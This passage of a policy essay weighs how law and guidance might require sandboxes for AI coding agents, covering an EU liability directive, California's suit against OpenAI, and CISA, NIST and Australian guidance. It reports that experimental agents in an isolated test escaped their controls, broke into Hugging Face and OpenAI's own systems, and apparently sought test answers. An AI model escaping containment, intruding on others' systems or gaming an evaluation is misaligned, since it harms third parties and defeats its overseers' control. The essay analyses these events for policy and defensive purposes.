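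But the directive covers little of what coding agents put at risk. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost or corrupted data only if they did not use it for work. Suppose an agent with no sandbox deletes a folder of family photos and a client's database from the same laptop. The developer might be compensated for the photos, but not for the database. If a free backup of the photos exists, there may be no loss to claim for. Stolen passwords don't fit the directive well either, because the thief copies the data without destroying it.

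Makers of office agents such as Cowork face more risk from the directive if people also use those agents on personal files. For agents sold mainly to professional developers, customers' contracts probably matter more than the directive.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models bypassed its isolation controls and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

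California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

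No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit relies on two laws that were not written for AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the business practices law.

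The penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion.

The case is about OpenAI's own test systems, so a win for California would not require Codex or any other harness to have a sandbox. It could still affect what makers say about their products, because a company that advertises a sandbox which often fails to start would be easier to sue for deception than one that promises nothing. Makers might respond by fixing their sandboxes, or just by describing them more cautiously.

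An earlier case suggests that a single suit may not change an industry. In 2016 the router maker ASUS settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had advertised security its routers lacked. ASUS agreed to a security programme with outside audits for 20 years, but the settlement did not bind other router makers. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found that routers in general still lacked basic protections. The comparison is loose because the complaint concerned different weaknesses.

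### What the voluntary measures say about isolation

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software companies, and more than 300 eventually signed. Signers promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor login and fewer default passwords. None of the goals mentions sandboxes. The closest goal is to reduce whole classes of software flaws, which would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

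The pledge is not legally binding, and each company chose how to measure its own progress. Many published reports of improvements, but there is no matched group of non-signers for comparison, so it's hard to tell which changes would have happened anyway. A similar pledge for agents might be most useful if it required makers to publish the contained share.

NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity and authorization by 2 April, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The identity and authorization work covers how to identify an agent to other systems, define its permissions and enforce them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work is not binding but often influences what buyers require.

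Identity and isolation protect different things. If an agent has its own account on a code server, with permission to propose changes but not delete anything, it can't delete other people's branches even when it runs in full access mode. A sandbox that allows access to the server wouldn't prevent those deletions if the agent used the developer's account. But a separate account doesn't protect the files on the developer's laptop, which the operating system still lets the agent change.

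The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives more direct advice on isolation. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. It recommends separating high-risk agents and using isolation "where possible" to limit the damage when an agent fails. It also suggests sandboxes for testing agents before deployment and as one way to limit what a newly deployed agent can do.

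The guidance is less helpful on defaults, because a maker could follow much of its advice without turning on a sandbox. It recommends "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms" to developers, but under "Secure by default" it says agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. A harness with approval prompts and no sandbox does roughly that. The guidance also suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against a policy, which resembles Claude Code's auto mode.

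It is also aimed mainly at governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and focuses on agents built into an organisation's systems. An individual developer who installs a coding agent on a laptop is unlikely to read it.

### Name the result or the technique?

A government could require a particular technique, such as a virtual machine, or require a result and let makers choose the method. The Cyber Resilience Act takes the second approach and describes its requirements as "technology-neutral".

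Rules that require a specific technique for containing agents are risky. A rule requiring AppContainer on Windows would have excluded the sandbox that OpenAI built for Codex after finding AppContainer too narrow. A rule requiring bubblewrap on Linux would have conflicted with Ubuntu's limit on namespaces. Legislators are slow to correct such mistakes. The European Commission doesn't have to submit its first evaluation of the Cyber Resilience Act until December 2030, and today's harnesses may be obsolete by then.

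But broad wording makes it easier to comply in name only. A company can satisfy Google's and Yahoo's DMARC rule with a policy that still delivers forged messages. Chung and colleagues found that 31% of domains with DNSSEC had not published all the records needed to check their signatures. Some Flatpaks have had permissions that let them escape their sandboxes. An agent maker could likewise turn on a sandbox that leaves every file readable and the network open, then call its product secure by default.

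A third option is to specify a result that an inspector can test. For example, a rule could require that, under the default settings, no command an agent runs can change a file outside the project or contact an unlisted address without the user's approval. It could also prohibit commands from running if the computer can't enforce those limits.

Claude Code would fail this test today because its sandbox is off by default. Cursor would fail because a classifier can approve exceptions in the user's place. Codex comes closer, but the fallback version of its Windows sandbox can't reliably block the network. Each company could fix these problems in its own way, and an inspector could check the result with a short script on an ordinary laptop.

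The test has weaknesses too. It would force Cursor to replace its classifier with approval prompts, which could drive some developers to full access mode. It also covers only commands, so an MCP server could still act without restriction. A better version might allow a model to approve exceptions but require the maker to publish how often that model is wrong.

Such a test would fit better in a technical standard than in the act itself. Standards are easier to revise, and a maker that doesn't follow one can still comply by documenting another solution that meets the act's requirements. This would leave room for better techniques, but a maker whose product has no default sandbox would have to explain in writing why the product is just as secure.

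The burden on open source developers looks like the weakest objection to the EU's approach, because volunteers who earn nothing from their work are exempt. But the exemption means a popular free harness could stay unconfined and attract developers who find the commercial ones too restrictive. Small companies face a greater burden than volunteers, because the act excuses them from fines for missing the first deadline to report a flaw or incident, but not from the duty to be secure by default. A free sandbox that already passes the test would help them more than an exemption, and governments could pay to maintain it.
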